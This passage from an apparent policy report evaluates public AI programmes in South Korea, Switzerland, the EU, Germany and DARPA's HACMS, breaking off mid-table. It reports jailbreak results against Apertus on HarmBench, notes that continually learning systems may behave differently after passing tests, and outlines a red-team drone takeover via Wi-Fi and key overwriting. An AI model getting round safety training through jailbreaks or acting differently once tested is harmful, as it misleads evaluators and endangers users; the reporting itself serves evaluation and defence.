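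The public chatbots could bring far more users. *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* (Kim, 2026) describes a free service without usage limits for the whole population. The companies must run at least half of the usage on their own Korean models and another 30% on models from other Korean firms. This guarantees traffic for Korean models, so message counts will be weak evidence of their quality. Better evidence would be people cancelling foreign services they already pay for.

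It is also unclear how much the competition changed what companies built. LG presented EXAONE 4.0 in July 2025, only a month after the launch, so it was building large models anyway. KT was not among the competition's teams, yet its latest model scored 11 on the December index, above the models from LG and SK Telecom. KT's model was newer, which may explain the higher score. The competition is more likely to have made a difference for Motif, because a start-up would find it harder than LG to pay for large training runs. But the government stopped backing Motif after one round, and nobody has shown what it would have built without help.

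### Reliability

Apertus made a modest contribution to reliability, mainly in how developers handle data. Other teams can reuse its opt-out filter and its version of Goldfish loss, and can consult a large test of where Goldfish loss fails. Researchers can also look for the source of a false or biased answer in the training data, which they can't do with most models. These contributions don't make the model's answers dependable enough for a hospital or a bank. The Swiss team warns that Apertus can invent facts and needs further testing before deployment.

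Apertus's resistance to misuse is mediocre. It fulfilled 32% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, while EuroLLM 22B, another fully open European model, fulfilled 8%. Most of the failures came from jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Apertus fulfilled 10% of the requests when testers asked directly. The team chose not to work on jailbreaks because anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safety training. The team expects whoever deploys Apertus to add a guardrail.

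The team also wrote a charter of 11 principles for the model's behaviour, such as preventing harm and keeping people in control, and used it to train the model's answers on controversial subjects. In a survey of 163 Swiss residents, on average 97% of those with an opinion on a principle agreed with it. Such agreement is unsurprising because the principles are so broad, and the survey did not measure how often Apertus follows them.

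In the second evaluation, the South Korean ministry praised LG's model for reliability and risk management. It did not publish the teams' individual scores, so a hospital or bank could not use that judgement to choose between the models. The competition was designed to produce capable models, and its main published results include no reusable safety tool or test.

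## Europe's "CERN for AI" and the Frontier AI Grand Challenge

For nearly ten years European AI researchers have asked for a laboratory that many countries would fund and run together, as they do with CERN. In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, promised in her programme for a second term to propose a "European AI Research Council" that would pool resources in a similar way. The Commission has since used the CERN comparison for programmes that look quite different from a shared laboratory. Its most direct attempt at a frontier model is a prize that gives computing time to a company-led group.

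### The blueprint

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), the think tank behind the €30–35 billion proposal, has described what the laboratory might look like in two reports. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024) argues that competing in large general-purpose models costs more than any one European government or company can afford. It makes trustworthy AI the laboratory's core mission because nobody yet knows how to make advanced systems safe and reliable, and argues that regulation and foreign companies are unlikely to solve the problem for Europe.

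The money was meant to secure competitive computing power. EuroHPC is the joint body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers. In 2024 its eight supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips, most from older generations. Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of that year.

The second report, from early 2025, proposes four kinds of work for the laboratory: research on interpretability and reliability, scaling up the approaches that succeed, applications for public problems, and hardware. Programme directors would fund outside teams, as at DARPA, while permanent staff would do the work that needs secrecy or close daily collaboration. DARPA-style agencies avoid hiring researchers permanently so that they can change direction easily. CFG's mixed design is meant to keep that freedom while still building a concentrated team.

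Representatives of the member countries would guard the mission. Two independent expert boards would support them, one to keep the work true to the mission and the other to advise on scaling and deployment. The first members would be the countries of the European Economic Area and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada, and others could join later in outer tiers. To avoid negotiating a new treaty, CFG proposes a joint undertaking, a kind of body, like EuroHPC, that the EU can set up under its existing treaties.

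CFG's evidence that Europe would use the results is thin. CFG cites a Deloitte finding that organisations that consider AI's outputs reliable are 24% more likely to adopt it. But companies may trust AI because they have already used it, so the finding doesn't show that a more reliable model would attract new users.

### What the Commission did under the same name

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, von der Leyen said she had launched the idea of a CERN for AI. The Commission has four main programmes in this area besides its prize.

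The 19 AI factories (EuroHPC JU, 2026) are supercomputers with free support for start-ups and small firms. CFG considers them useful for start-ups and academics but too small and scattered for frontier work, since each could spend at most €400 million on computing, enough for about 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips. The gigafactories would be several times larger, but construction has not begun.

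RAISE is a programme for AI in science. Its pilot includes a call for fundamental research on AI itself, and CFG hopes it will coordinate Europe's existing research groups and give them more resources.

The European Frontier AI Initiative comes closest to the original idea. The Commission announced this joint project with France and Germany in October 2025 and launched it at a summit in Berlin the next month. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* welcomes the plan for a public-private non-profit that would develop more capable and more reliable models, then hand promising projects to private investors. The founders promised it would be the best-funded non-profit of its kind in the world.

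CFG also listed five things the founders still had to get right: a precise mission, resource sharing, protection against theft, the choice of leaders, and quick decision-making. It expected the initiative to start work in the first quarter of 2026. According to the European Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI* (2026), a forum of developers, investors and other experts would first meet on 23 April to discuss how the initiative could best achieve its objectives, so important parts of the design were evidently still open that spring.

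### Why critics say this is not a CERN

Hoos and Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of the European research confederation CAIRNE, accuse the Commission of taking a popular name and changing its meaning. They list six things that made CERN work. Governments founded it by treaty. It is funded only by public money, and neither industry nor any single country or organisation controls it. Each member country sends one scientific and one political delegate to the governing body. The treaty secures substantial funding for decades. The work happens in one place. Scientists from all the member countries spend time there and take home what they have learned.

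By this standard, a network of data centres and a set of research grants plainly do not amount to a CERN. CFG's blueprint would not meet it either, because it relies on a joint undertaking instead of a treaty and includes funding from companies.

It is less clear that AI needs a treaty organisation like CERN. Governments can plan a particle accelerator decades ahead because no company is trying to build a better one first. A treaty organisation for AI might spend its first few years on negotiation and ratification while the frontier advanced by dozens of ECI points. Hoos and Irgens have a stronger argument for stable funding. Researchers are unlikely to leave well-paid jobs for an institute whose budget might disappear after the next election, and none of the Commission's programmes offers a guarantee like CERN's.

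The Commission's reasoning is mainly financial. According to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, public bodies will commit to buying computing time from the gigafactories, which should give private investors enough confidence to pay for most of the construction. The EU would get far more computing power for each public euro than if it built everything itself. But the plan works only if investors believe there will be customers besides public bodies.

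### The gigafactories so far

EuroHPC opened the competition for up to seven AI gigafactories on 30 July 2026. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists minimums of 75,000 advanced AI chips for each of four medium sites and 100,000 for each of three large ones. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* breaks the headline investment of €30 billion into up to €10 billion from European and national budgets and at least €20 billion from private investors. The EU would pay up to €500 million for each medium site and up to €1 billion for each large one, for a maximum of €5 billion, and national governments would match the EU's contribution.

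The EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion of its share, or about a thirtieth of the headline figure. The rest of its share depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which the member states have yet to agree on. Agence Europe reports that a medium site can receive up to €100 million in a first phase, which requires at least 25,000 chips, and up to €400 million in a second, which requires 75,000. A company that bids now therefore has to plan for the full site without knowing whether most of the public money will arrive.

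Bids were originally due on 12 November. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that none had come in and that the deadline had moved to 3 December. The lack of bids three weeks before the original deadline is weak evidence of low interest by itself, because bidders on large contracts often bid in the last days. But two more delays followed. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gave bidders for medium sites until 4 February 2027, so that governments could finish their budget procedures. ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026) reports that on 25 November EuroHPC moved the deadline for large sites to 30 December.

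Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, called the earlier delay very regrettable. In Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende* (2026), she explains that member states had asked for time to arrange their financing. She also points to the 77 projects that companies and governments proposed when the Commission first asked for interest, though expressing interest requires little commitment and many of those projects may never become bids. Some countries are clearly preparing, including Portugal, whose government has promised its candidate site a grid connection of up to 260 megavolt-amperes and is discussing a joint bid with Spain.

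The more serious doubt is about customers. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports three participants' concern that few European companies want to rent chips to train their own models. Industry experts, who estimate that about 30% of current demand is for training models and 70% for running them, also object to a requirement to split capacity equally between the two. CNA's *Half of OVHcloud capacity is available, AI model launching in early 2027* (2026) reports that Octave Klaba, who runs the French cloud company OVHcloud, considers national gigafactory plans "doomed to failure", partly because he thinks a proposed €200 million of public purchases over five years is too little to support the private investment. Klaba has a reason to oppose subsidised data centres, since he would compete with them, but 110 of his company's 250 connected megawatts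 still have no customers, which supports his point about demand.

If EuroHPC signs contracts in the first half of 2027 and the operators use the full 18 months allowed, the first sites will open in the second half of 2028. That is later than the 2027 date that Abecassis and colleagues' pooling plan relied on, and a leading training run will probably cost much more by the time the sites open. The sites would use foreign hardware, since the Commission has signed letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm.

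### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

The Grand Challenge moved much faster. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announced it on 13 February 2026 as a contest to choose one project to train a frontier model on EuroHPC machines. Applicants had two months, and the Commission named the winner on 19 June.

Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"* (2026) sets out the rules. A private company established and controlled in the EU had to lead, though universities could join. Applicants had to have built models with more than 100 billion parameters and to have expertise in all the official EU languages. The model needed at least 400 billion parameters, a modular design, open weights and full compliance with the EU's AI Act. None of the listed requirements included new work on interpretability or reliability, which CFG had wanted at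 the centre of a European laboratory.

The size rule is a weak test of ambition because a model can meet it and still perform poorly. The Commission suggested a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token, so two models with 400 billion parameters can differ tenfold in compute per token. The Commission also set the goal of a model designed to outperform state-of-the-art systems on a range of relevant tasks, but its announcement didn't specify the tasks or the date of the comparison. The date matters because, at the recent pace, the frontier would rise by about 19 ECI points between the challenge's launch and a model release in June 2027.

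EUROPA, a consortium led by the Milan company Domyn (formerly iGenius), won the Frontier AI Grand Challenge. The European Commission said it chose EUROPA because the consortium would strengthen Europe's capacity to develop advanced AI on its own infrastructure (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). Domyn's earlier models had 263 billion and 355 billion parameters and were aimed at regulated businesses such as banks (heise, *400 Billion Parameter Model*). According to 葉's *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (2026), EUROPA's partners include two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, and its planned model would have about 500 billion parameters.

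### What the prize buys

The prize is access to up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year. A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that developers keep usefully busy 40% of the time, performs about 1.26 × 10²² operations in a year:

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 1.26 × 10²²

A thousand such chips would provide about 1.3 × 10²⁵. Scaling this to the actual prize requires an estimate of how many chips EuroHPC has and how fast they are.

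In 2024, Juijn and colleagues counted machines with about 4,500 H100 chips, which have roughly the assumed speed, and about 27,200 older chips. If each older chip is a third as fast as an H100, these machines equal about 13,600 H100s. The count excludes JUPITER, the newer German supercomputer. Agence Europe reports 25,000 processors for Europe's most powerful AI factory, presumably JUPITER. Treating each of those as one H100 brings the total to about 38,600, and 2.5% of that is about 960 chips.

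The full prize would therefore supply about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 8.4 million chip-hours. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier for Apertus, that is worth about $17 million. The figure could be lower, because the Commission promised "up to" 2.5%, or higher, because EuroHPC is adding machines. Doubling the estimate would not change its order of magnitude.

This is enough to train a large model if each token uses only a small share of the parameters. If EUROPA devotes half of the prize to the main training run and uses 40 billion of its 500 billion parameters for each token, the 6ND formula gives about 25 trillion training tokens, more than the 15 trillion used for Apertus. If every token passed through all 500 billion parameters, the same compute would cover only 2 trillion tokens. The other half of the prize would have to cover experiments, failed runs and reinforcement learning.

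### Does Domyn have another computer?

Domyn's own computing power could matter much more than the prize. Clubic's *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres* (2026) reports that the consortium can also use a cluster of 5,760 Nvidia Blackwell chips. If each chip is twice as fast as an H100, the cluster could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, roughly 12 times as many as the prize provides.

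The company's own announcement doesn't confirm this. Domyn (2026) says that it "is building" one of the largest AI supercomputers in regulated industries with Nvidia and the United Arab Emirates, but doesn't give the number of chips or say that EUROPA will use the machine. Stanciuc (2026), in *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt*, reports that in August the company raised about $1.1 billion, roughly 90% of it as loans, to expand Colosseum, a supercomputer it had built with Nvidia in southern Italy. Domyn very probably has or will soon have substantial computing power of its own, but it isn't safe to assume that EUROPA can use it. With that much debt, the company may need to rent the chips to paying customers.

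The table compares the possible compute with that of other models. The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are outside estimates, and the other rows come from calculations in this and earlier sections.

| | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.5 |
| EUROPA's prize, if one run used all of it | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 |
| Reported Domyn cluster, for a year | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 12 |
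| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 40 |

With the prize alone, EUROPA would be trained with less compute than GPT-4 was four years earlier. Better methods let developers get more capability from the same compute, so EUROPA could still easily beat GPT-4, but it is very unlikely to match the frontier of mid-2027. Even a full year of training on the reported cluster would give it less than a third of the compute used for Grok 4, which will be about two years old by then.

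### Progress and likely use

Domyn has started training EUROPA's model on European supercomputers and plans to present it in June 2027, according to Portfolio's *Bármikor lekapcsolhatják Európát az Egyesült Államok gigacégei* (2026), which relays a Financial Times interview with chief executive Uljan Sharka. Until then outsiders can't test the model, and the nearest substitute is Domyn Edge, a 4-billion-parameter model that Domyn released in October. Domyn trained it on 13 trillion tokens using EuroHPC's Leonardo supercomputer in Italy. Training it showed that Domyn can complete a run on public hardware, but the run took only about 3 × 10²³ operations, a fortieth of the compute awarded to EUROPA.

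Sharka thinks Europe has the technology to compete but is held back by a lack of investment and by cautious buyers, who prefer established suppliers from Silicon Valley. He has an obvious interest in persuading those buyers to change, but he is also admitting that a finished model would not automatically find users. EUROPA's best chance may be with public bodies that work in smaller languages such as Maltese and Lithuanian. An open model that handled all 24 official languages equally well would be useful to them even if it trailed the frontier by a year or two, as long as it beat the free models available by then.

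The EU had already paid for work on this problem. In its Large AI Grand Challenge of 2024, four companies (Lingua Custodia, Multiverse Computing, Textgain and Tilde) shared 8 million chip-hours on EuroHPC machines. EUROPA alone will get about as many, mostly on faster chips. Tilde, from Latvia, used its share to train TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model for European languages, and released the weights in 2025. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of about 20 universities, companies and computing centres with a budget of €37.4 million, has been working on open models for all the official EU languages since February 2025. Its early releases included small single-language models of about 2 billion parameters, which are more useful to researchers comparing training data than to the public. EUROPA will therefore add whatever a much larger model can do in these languages that the TildeOpen and OpenEuroLLM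 models cannot.

A European company has also passed the contest's size threshold without winning it. In September 2026 Multiverse Computing (2026) launched Quasar, a model with 438 billion parameters. The company reports that Quasar scored 43 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, against 30 for Mistral Medium 3.5, and 69.3 on a test of practical computer work, against 89.1 for Claude Opus 5. Multiverse specialises in compressing models, so Quasar may be built on another developer's model, and it supports only English and Spanish. But its release weakens the claim that Europe needed a public prize to get a model of this size. Domyn might well have built one without the prize too, since it already had a 355-billion-parameter model and soon raised more than 60 times the prize's estimated value. It is less clear whether Domyn would have covered all 24 languages or published the weights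 without the contest's rules, so the public money has probably made the most difference to language coverage and open release.

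## Germany's Next Frontier AI Challenge

SPRIND, Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, announced its Next Frontier AI initiative in December 2025. The competition excludes approaches like Domyn's, which is to build a larger version of a familiar kind of model. In *Leapfrogging Our Way to European Sovereignty in AI* (2025), SPRIND promises at least three European frontier laboratories within five to seven years, "not by entering the current LLM race, but by leapfrogging to the next frontier".

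The argument relies on the S-curve, the idea that a technology improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off until a new technology starts its own curve. According to The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition*, SPRIND expects European teams to lose on cost and speed if they copy today's leaders. It thinks early expertise matters more than capital when a field moves to a new curve. SPRIND may be right, but the leaders' steady gain of about 14 ECI points a year gives no sign that the current curve is flattening.

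SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI Challenge* (2026), a presentation for applicants, rules out copies of existing models, small efficiency gains, fine-tuning for a single field and plans that depend mainly on scale. To qualify, a team had to present an approach that promised at least a tenfold improvement on at least one important measure, such as data efficiency, energy consumption or the ability to learn continuously (SPRIND, 2026). Continuous learning has no obvious unit, so it is hard to say what a tenfold improvement in it would mean. When SPRIND announced the winners of the first selection, it did not say which measure each team had chosen or what the agency would compare the results with.

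### Stages, jury and terms

| Stage | Teams | Maximum per team | Total | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (from July 2026) | 10 | €3 million | €30 million | February 2027 |
| 2 | 6 | €8 million | €48 million | October 2027 |
| 3 | 3 | €15.5 million | €46.5 million | July 2028 |

If SPRIND pays every team the maximum, it will spend €124.5 million, which it rounds to €125 million. Each winning team will receive €26.5 million. The seven teams that drop out will receive €45 million between them, which is reasonable for a programme that funds projects unlikely to succeed.

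Before the main competition, SPRIND ran a smaller one, *Next Frontier AI Concepts*, to keep promising teams together until July. It offered each team up to €200,000 and then up to €300,000.

The jury has ten members, including Neil Lawrence of Cambridge University, SAP's chief technology officer Philipp Herzig and Johannes Otterbach, the SPRIND adviser who helped start the competition. They assess the approach, the work plan, the team and the economic prospects. None of these criteria is about safety or reliability. After each stage the jury can let a team continue, tell it to change direction or stop it.

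In stage 1, teams should produce first evidence, such as a technical report, and experiments that suggest a way to scale up. In stage 2, they should confirm or refute that this way works and find "technical secrets" that improve relevant measures by a factor of five to ten. By the end of the final stage, they should have a working prototype that users are already testing. SPRIND had published no stage 1 results by early December 2026, and none were due before the February review.

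SPRIND takes no shares in return for the funding. The teams own their results, although SPRIND can use them for its own purposes. If a team doesn't exploit its results commercially, SPRIND can require it to license them to others on fair terms. This right lasts for three years after the agreement ends. The terms in the presentation don't require teams to publish their models, whereas the EU's Grand Challenge does. The public would therefore benefit mainly through what the companies sell and the jobs they create.

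Each laboratory must have its real headquarters in the EU, Britain, Israel or a European Free Trade Association country such as Switzerland. But SPRIND will have no shareholder vote if an American company later offers to buy one of the laboratories.

### Who would supply the billion euros

SPRIND hopes that each of the three winners will then raise about €1 billion. According to The Next Web, this money is not in the competition's budget and would have to come from outside investors. Rhein-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) gives the target as at least €1 billion per team on the open market by the end of June 2028, while SPRIND now refers to public and private investors and to autumn 2028. The combined total of about €3 billion would be about 24 times what SPRIND is spending.

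Venture capital funds and large companies are both possible sources of funding. According to the venture capital firm NEA, SAP committed more than €1 billion when it bought Prior Labs in May 2026. Prior Labs is a young company whose AI makes predictions from tables of data, so the deal shows that a European company will spend that much on a specialised alternative to language models. But SAP was buying a product for its own business, and a winner that sold itself this way would no longer be an independent laboratory.

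A billion euros would also cover less than a fifth of one leading training run in 2028, under the earlier cost projection. The winners would still need a much cheaper method, or a field where the leaders' large runs don't help much.

Timing is another problem. Allison Duettmann, a jury member who runs the Foresight Institute, told SPRIND that there may be two or three years left in which a new European frontier laboratory could still matter. If she is right, most of that time will have passed before the winners have the money to build one.

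### The ten teams

Three of the ten teams are from Germany, two each from Britain, France and Switzerland, and one from Italy. SPRIND's *Ten Teams Selected for Next Frontier AI* (2026) names eight of the teams: Aionic Labs, UMA, Weight Space Labs, Continuous Intelligence, Paradigma, After Labs, Feyer and Ontic Labs. The other two were still keeping their names secret in late September. SPRIND lists the teams' approaches without matching them to names, but some teams have described their own work.

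Ontic Labs, from Tübingen, is building world models, which predict how a scene will change, for example whether a cup will fall if a robot lets go of it. According to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026), where co-founder Wieland Brendel works, the models will learn physics from large amounts of video, so that robots no longer need to be programmed for each task. Video is plentiful, but it doesn't record the forces on a robot's hand.

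Feyer, also from Tübingen, wants AI to invent industrial hardware such as microscopes and optical devices. Cyber Valley, the regional research network, says the company combines AI with physics simulations to generate and evaluate designs. A simulator can check thousands of designs without anyone building them, so this approach has a clear measure of success if the simulator is accurate.

Aionic Labs in Zurich works on time series, which are sequences of measurements such as a heart trace or a turbine's vibrations. It argues that language models can't reason about these signals and that existing time-series models can't use text. Its OpenTSLM method combines the two kinds of model, so that a single model could, for example, read a heart trace together with the patient's notes and explain its conclusion.

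SPRIND also mentions continual learning, in which a system would update its world model with every interaction, whereas most models stop changing after training. This could avoid a lot of retraining, but new lessons can overwrite old ones. Continual learning also makes safety testing harder, because a system that passed a test may behave differently a few months later.

Other teams want to automate scientific discovery. The most unusual approach is to train a model on the weights of other neural networks, aimed at making language models far more efficient.

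### Learning from other networks' weights

Judging by its name, Weight Space Labs probably takes the last approach, which has the most detailed published evidence. A group at the University of St. Gallen has developed the idea for several years, partly with SPRIND funding, and SPRIND says one of the ten teams is a St. Gallen spin-out. In *Why Models Are AI's Next Training Dataset with Damian Borth* (The TWIML AI Podcast, 2026), the group's head argues that trained networks already contain the results of millions of hours of computing, so developers shouldn't start from raw data each time.

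Hanna, Falk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GeoSANE* on models that analyse satellite images. They downloaded 103 such models from Hugging Face, with about 38 billion parameters in total. Their method then works in four steps.

1. It cuts each network's weights into pieces of 230 numbers and labels each piece with its layer and position. This produces about 165 million pieces, which play the same role as tokens of text in a language model.

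2. A network with 900 million parameters, called an autoencoder, learns to compress these pieces into a short summary and rebuild the original weights from it.

3. To create a new model, the user supplies an ordinary one, for example a network trained on everyday photographs. The autoencoder summarises its weights, picks random points close to that summary and turns each point back into a full set of weights.

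4. Hanna and colleagues generate ten candidates this way, keep the best three and train them briefly on the task they want done.

The autoencoder's training minimises a combination of two errors:

loss = (1 − γ) × reconstruction error + γ × contrastive error

The reconstruction error is the squared difference between the original weights and the rebuilt ones. The contrastive error is small when a network's summary is close to that of a slightly noisy copy and far from those of other networks. Minimizing it should place similar models near each other, so that a point between them also produces a working model. The parameter γ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two errors.

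The table gives results for four of the ten tasks. The scores use different measures, all with a maximum of 100. The second column shows results for the photograph model used as the starting point, after the same amount of further training.

| Task | Trained from scratch | Photograph model | GeoSANE | Best earlier satellite model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land use (EuroSAT) | 95.0 | 97.8 | 99.1 | 99.4 |
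| Land cover (BigEarthNet) | 69.8 | 82.6 | 88.7 | 88.6 |
| Land-cover maps (DFC2020) | 46.8 | 47.9 | 54.3 | 49.8 |
| Flood maps (Sen1Floods11) | 81.0 | 85.2 | 89.6 | 90.9 |

GeoSANE beat the best earlier satellite model on five of the ten tasks and came within 1.3 points on the rest. Hanna and colleagues took the earlier models' scores from other papers, so small differences mean little. The comparison with the photograph model is more informative because they tested both models themselves, and GeoSANE scored 1 to 6.5 points higher. When they left the satellite models out of the autoencoder's training, most of this gain disappeared, which is good evidence that the method transfers knowledge from one set of weights to another.

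The paper claims that GeoSANE's small models beat those made by standard compression methods on every dataset. But in the paper's own results for fMoW, a test of recognising places from above, GeoSANE's smallest model scored 17.7 and the best compressed model scored 25.5.

None of this establishes a tenfold gain. Hanna and colleagues trained GeoSANE on a single H100 chip, but they don't compare its total compute with that of the earlier models. A third-party summary of The TWIML AI Podcast episode gives 350 chip-hours against 12,000, which would be a 34-fold saving, but those figures don't appear in the paper. Any such figure would also leave out the compute used to train the 103 models that GeoSANE learned from. Leaving that out is fair for someone who wants to build a flood detector with little compute, since those models already exist. This omission matters more for a laboratory that wants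 to pass the frontier, because the leading companies keep their best weights secret. The method would have to learn from open models, which are months behind, and produce something better than any of them.

### From a small gain to a large one

A tenfold gain in a small experiment may shrink, stay the same or grow at a larger scale. Suppose a new method needs a tenth of the usual compute for a model that normally takes 10²¹ operations, and that its advantage halves with each tenfold increase in compute. It would be five times as efficient as the ordinary method at 10²² operations and 1.25 times as efficient at 10²⁴. At 10²⁵, still below the compute used for GPT-4, it would be less efficient than the ordinary method. A single small experiment can't show whether the advantage will last.

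Some problems also appear only in long runs, as the Apertus team found with its faster number format.

SPRIND's milestones account for this by asking for families of models in stage 1. Measuring the gain at several sizes is the right way to estimate a trend, but the teams can't test whether the trend holds at frontier scale. If a winner spent half of its €26.5 million on chips, at the $2 an hour assumed earlier and treating a euro as a dollar, it could run about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations over the two years. That is about a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4. Even if the method was ten times as efficient, the result would match a conventional run only a fifth the size of Grok 4's, and by July 2028 Grok 4 will be three years old. Investors would therefore have to rely on an extrapolation to larger models. This is less of a problem for Feyer or Aionic Labs, which may not need such large models.

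The gap is especially wide for weight-space learning. The largest networks in GeoSANE's tests had about 300 million parameters. A single model the size of Apertus would fill about 300 million pieces, nearly twice as many as the entire satellite collection. The ICML conference talk *Weight Space Learning* also lists an unsolved mathematical problem among the field's main challenges. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the network's list of weights but not its behaviour. Ten neurons can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, and large models have thousands in each layer, so the autoencoder has to recognise that very different lists can describe the same network.

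A gain on one measure may also have little practical value. Japan's Fifth Generation project reached the lower end of its speed target but gave companies no reason to buy its machines. A model that uses a tenth of the energy but makes twice as many mistakes would meet SPRIND's entry rule and still be of little use to a hospital.

### Whether the leaders would simply copy it

A leading company could regain its full advantage by copying a team's method. If the company has 50 times the team's compute, it still has a 50-fold advantage after both adopt a method that is ten times as efficient. The team keeps its lead only while the company doesn't know about the method or doesn't believe in it.

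SPRIND's timetable makes this harder. A team that publishes a convincing report for the February 2027 review would wait until autumn 2028 for large-scale funding, so a leading company would have more than a year and a half to try the idea first. A team can keep the essential details to itself, and stage 2's emphasis on secrets encourages this. But the team also needs to convince outside investors, which is easier when independent researchers have reproduced the result. The St. Gallen group has already published its method and announced the release of its code.

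Newcomers sometimes win. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI, then a far smaller organisation, built the GPT models on it. This supports SPRIND's belief that a new method can give newcomers a chance, although OpenAI later needed billions of dollars from Microsoft to exploit the method.

Teams that depend on unusual data are better protected from rivals. Costard, who runs SPRIND's competitions, sees industrial data and manufacturing as possible European strengths, according to tportal's *Njemačka kreće u lov na Ameriku i Kinu milijunskim projektom*. A rival could copy Aionic Labs' published method within weeks, but couldn't easily copy ten years of sensor readings from a factory that had agreed to work only with Aionic. Success there would give Europe a strong specialist company, but would not end the dependence on foreign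 general-purpose models that SPRIND gives as a reason for the programme.

### Would private investors have paid?

Investors are clearly willing to take the kind of risk this competition takes, although SPRIND describes its task as using public money for "breakthroughs others can't risk". In the months before SPRIND chose the ten teams, three young European companies raised about $2.75 billion, roughly 20 times the competition's budget. AMI Labs in Paris raised over $1 billion, Ineffable Intelligence in London $1.1 billion and Recursive Superintelligence, also in London, $650 million. Radical Ventures, an investment firm, counts about $15 billion in new laboratories that pursue general intelligence, including developers of world models.

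Ineffable works on systems that keep learning throughout their lifetimes, one of the subjects SPRIND is funding. Its funding round was partly public, with Britain's Sovereign AI Fund among the backers, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Ineffable Intelligence and the Rise of AI Superlearners* (2026).

Otterbach replies that three bets are not enough and that Europe needs thirty, all majority-owned by Europeans. His point about ownership is fair, since foreign investors may eventually move a company or sell it, but he gives no reason for the number thirty. The large funding rounds also don't prove that a little-known university team could raise its first few million euros, the stage at which SPRIND's grants would make the most difference.

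Prior Labs is a more troubling example for SPRIND because it started at about that size. Fortune (2025) reported that it raised €9 million privately in February 2025, three times a stage 1 grant, for a model that wasn't a chatbot. SAP bought the company fifteen months later. This one success shows that private money was available for at least some unconventional European research, though not how many similar teams failed to find investors. If a team in the competition could have raised €3 million privately anyway, the grant has mostly saved its founders from selling shares.

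The Challenge also shouldn't be credited with earlier research such as GeoSANE, which Hanna and colleagues published four months before the competition began, with support from an earlier SPRIND project, the Swiss National Science Foundation, the European Space Agency and the US National Science Foundation. As suggested for AI Forge, evaluators could compare accepted teams with rejected ones, here the teams that pitched in June 2026 and lost.

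## DARPA's programmes for verified and self-repairing software

DARPA, the agency behind AI Forge, has the longest public record of funding reliability components. Two of its programmes addressed flaws that let an attacker take control of a computer. High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which began in 2012, paid researchers to prove that small, critical pieces of code had no such flaws. The AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, paid teams to build AI systems that find and repair flaws in existing code.

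### How a small kernel contains an attack

A drone's computer may run its camera software alongside the software that handles communication with the pilot. If nothing keeps them apart, a flaw in one exposes the other. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) describes an attack that exploited this on an unprotected drone. The attackers entered over Wi-Fi, reached the camera software and used a weakness in memory protection to access the encryption keys. They overwrote the keys and took over the aircraft from their own ground station.

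HACMS relied on seL4 to prevent this. seL4 is a microkernel, a small operating-system core that has full control of the hardware, while all other software runs outside it with limited rights. The kernel divides the computer into partitions. A program can use a piece of memory, a device or a message channel only if it holds a "capability", a permission that the kernel checks on each use. Engineers can give the camera's partition access to the camera and the Wi-Fi but not to the flight controls. An attacker who takes over that partition gets only the partition's permissions.

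This fails if the kernel itself has a bug. Its designers at NICTA, an Australian research centre, therefore used proof-checking software to prove that seL4's 10,000 lines of code do exactly what a written specification requires. Unlike testing, which covers only the inputs somebody tries, a proof covers every possible input. They also proved that the kernel enforces the separation between partitions and that the compiled program behaves like the source code.

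Fisher, Launchbury and Richards explain in *The HACMS program* (2017) that seL4's existence was crucial to DARPA's decision to fund HACMS. The kernel predates the programme, although trade press reports sometimes describe it as a product of HACMS. DARPA deserves credit for showing that seL4 works in real vehicles, but not for the original proof.

### The red-team tests

HACMS ran in three 18-month phases. Security Affairs' *seL4, Hack-proof DARPA-derived micro kernel goes open source tomorrow* gives an estimated cost of $60 million. The aircraft part cost $18 million, according to Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests*. Its researchers worked on a hobby quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. DARPA had a red team of professional hackers attack the two aircraft before the work began and after each phase.

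| Test | What the attackers had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original vehicles | Source code and documents, for six weeks | Took over both |
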